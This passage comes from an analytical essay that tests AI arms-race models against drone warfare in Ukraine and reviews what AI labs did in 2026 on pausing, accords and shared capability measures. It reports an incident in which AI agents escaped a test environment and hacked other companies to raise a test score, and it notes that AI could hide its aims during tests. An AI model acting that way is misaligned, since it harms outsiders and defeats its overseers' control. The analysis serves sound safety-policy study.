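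Dasdan also suggests why a threatened state might race harder than the models predict. If the state sees defeat as certain and immediate, but an AI disaster as uncertain and distant, it may concentrate on avoiding defeat. That resembles the choice in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, where most people gambled to escape a certain loss.

Kempkey and colleagues ask whether wars other than those between great powers could make people more likely to lose control of advanced AI. Russia's invasion of Ukraine fits their definition because only one side is a great power. Besides hasty deployment under wartime pressure, they suggest two ways such a war could lead to loss of control. A state worn down by a long war could let AI replace the officials and officers who would otherwise supervise it. People in a war zone might also lack the information, legal authority or physical safety needed to find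 a failing system and shut it down.

Kempkey and colleagues call the link between smaller wars and loss of control their most speculative hypothesis and do not quantify it. They are also unsure that war would add more pressure than ordinary competition between AI developers. Their main counterargument is that war can also make commanders prefer reliable systems, because an unpredictable one may cause a military or political disaster.

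Ukraine reduced state inspection of drones, but its armed forces also held back software that chose its own targets because it made too many mistakes. The idea that AI could replace overstretched people fits Ukraine's need to do more with fewer pilots, but a drone's guidance software only follows a shape across a picture. The war shows how willing an army under pressure is to delegate work to software, but not what happens if that software is capable enough to pursue its own aims.

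### Four assumptions checked against the war

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every increase in safety slows a team by the same amount. In Ukraine, the effect on performance varied with the safeguard. Keeping the power to abort a strike reduced hits under jamming, while having humans classify targets probably increased them somewhat. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that poorly tested military AI can misidentify targets and fail in battle, and gives the example of software trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

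If the first 0.3 of safety in the model did not slow development, because a system without it would fail anyway, the rival would gain nothing by going below 0.3. The leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 could then keep a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.2, but it would still give up half of full safety.

The models also assume that a disaster harms everyone, whoever causes it, but most drone failures don't. If Ukrainian software mistakes a Ukrainian vehicle for a Russian one, Ukraine loses soldiers and Russia gains. An army that suffers from its own mistakes has a strong reason to prevent them, and fear of friendly fire best explains why Ukraine still has people confirm targets. A lab in Gan's model bears only a third of the labs' losses from the danger it adds, and none of the harm to the public. Such a lab is therefore likely to be less careful than Ukraine's example suggests. Harm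 to civilians in Russian-held areas is the best comparison within the war, because Ukraine has less to lose from those errors, but there is too little evidence on how carefully its crews avoid such harm.

Being first has mattered less in the war than in the models. A new antenna or guidance module gives an army an edge until the enemy adapts, often within weeks, and neither side has won the war by fielding a better drone first. In Gan's model, halving the share of the prize at stake cuts the proportion of their computing power that racing labs devote to capability research from 50 to 8 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent. By that logic, short-lived advantages should have made the drone race less intense. They haven't, probably because each temporary advantage saves lives and ground, and because losing the war could be permanent. The models combine the reward for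 arriving first and the penalty for coming second in one prize, but in the war the penalty is much larger than the reward.

The two armies learn about much of each other's progress by collecting wrecks and watching each other's videos, but wrecks leave doubt about what the software does, as with Russia's V2U. What they learn has helped both sides copy each other, which fits Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information.

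Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about secrecy. When firms can temporarily hide a new capability, restraint is harder to sustain because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The two results are compatible because teams in the older model choose only once. They have no agreement to enforce, so knowing that a rival is close only adds pressure. Firms in the newer model can respond to each other's moves, so they can use the information to punish a breach. Russia and Ukraine have had this information about each other, but no agreement to enforce.

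### How advanced AI differs from a drone

A faulty drone can kill the people near it, and a fault in shared guidance software can cause such deaths in many places, but the army can ground the remaining drones. If developers lost control of an advanced AI system, the damage might spread far beyond them and be impossible to undo. An army can accept a certain failure rate in $400 drones because it can replace them, but that approach makes no sense when a single failure could be irreversible.

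Feedback might also come too late. Drone makers find many faults by sending new versions to the front every few weeks. In Gan's 18-month scenario, the second half of the progress in capability takes about three months and carries three-quarters of the danger, so developers would spend the first 15 months learning from systems that carried only a quarter of it. Gan assumed this pattern rather than measured it, but any race that speeds up towards the end leaves less time to learn when the danger is greatest.

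Some failures to control AI are discovered while people can still respond. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. But a more capable system might be harder to catch. Drone software that mistakes a tractor for a tank makes the same mistake in front of an inspector, whereas an AI system that pursued hidden aims might behave well during a test.

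Most leading AI developers are companies, which makes caution easier in some ways and harder in others. A company that falls behind may lose its market or go bankrupt, but it doesn't risk invasion. Its government can also impose the same rule on it and all its domestic rivals, whereas nobody can impose one on both Russia and Ukraine. Dasdan objects that strict national rules may drive development to less cautious countries, and software moves more easily than a factory. A company's interests are also narrower than a state's. In both of the 2026 models, labs fear a disaster only because it would end their profits, and they give no weight to the harm to everyone else.

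These differences limit which parts of the models the war can inform:

| Part of the model | What the war can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of safety | It varies by safeguard and can be negative | Whether keeping advanced AI under control slows its development |
| Enmity | Enemies at war still keep safeguards that protect their own troops | How AI companies, or Washington and Beijing, rate a rival's success |
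| Lead over a rival | Rivals can copy hardware and erode a lead within weeks | Whether AI that helps to build its successor makes a lead grow |
| Prize for being first | An intense race doesn't need a lasting prize | Whether the first advanced AI would bring one |
| Shared disaster | Almost nothing | How likely it is, and how bad |
| Safety research | Combat experience can replace some testing | How quickly research can make advanced AI safer |

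In RAND's model, whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends largely on the prize for winning and the disaster all sides would share. The war therefore can't settle which of the two describes AI development.

### What AI developers did in 2026

The developers' own conduct is more relevant evidence on those points, although much of it consists of public statements. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Fortune (2026). They said in their statement that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, but they did not ask for a pause,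 according to The Decoder's summary.

Besides signing statements, OpenAI paused parts of its work on its most advanced models after its agents' break-in, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring (making AI pursue the intended goals and watching what it does) well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. A pause is better evidence of caution than a statement because it delays the company's own work. Despite competitive pressure, both OpenAI and Ukrainian soldiers became more careful after their own systems visibly failed. The soldiers began to distrust targeting software after it labelled one of their own as Russian.

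One lab's restraint may achieve little. In Gan's scenario, if one of the three labs almost stops its capability research, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about a quarter of the improvement that a rule for all three would bring.

On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. Each promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of AI development. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race in his model, because each lab would still gain as much from going faster.

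More work on safety could still reduce the danger. If every lab raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. The same increase combined with a common limit on research would bring it to about 4 per cent. The model does not cover how well the audits would work. Inspection matters most if it finds faults that a developer would want to fix anyway, as testing a sample from a batch of drones can.

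On 30 November, OpenAI proposed the missing limit in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that labs would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), Altman and Brockman thought that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

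Such limits need a measure that rivals accept. Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. He published OpenAI's own figures, although they let competitors see more clearly where the company stood. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern.

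Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing its equivalent figures and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan objected that perplexity doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore push labs to put more effort into that stage. Something similar happens in Gan's model, where labs that have to spend more on safety respond by racing faster.

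Publishing the figures could help if the labs agree on limits, because it would make hidden leads less likely, which favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Without an agreement, each lab would only know better how close its rivals are, which can lead to less safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Self-reported figures are also weak protection against cheating. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, reported other measures, including how much of the company's research AI performs. Anthropic said it planned to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data to check these measures.

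Anthropic added that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on slowing down. A company in a trust dilemma would say this because it wants restraint if others show it too. A company in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same, since it gives up nothing by offering to slow down until the others accept. Companies also have commercial motives. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warning that government intervention could mainly protect the firms already in the lead.

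Whether the labs are in a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma would become clear only if they adopted limits and each could verify that the others were complying. In a trust dilemma they would keep to the limits, while in a prisoner's dilemma each would look for a way around them. By early December 2026 they had exchanged proposals and data but had not agreed on a limit.
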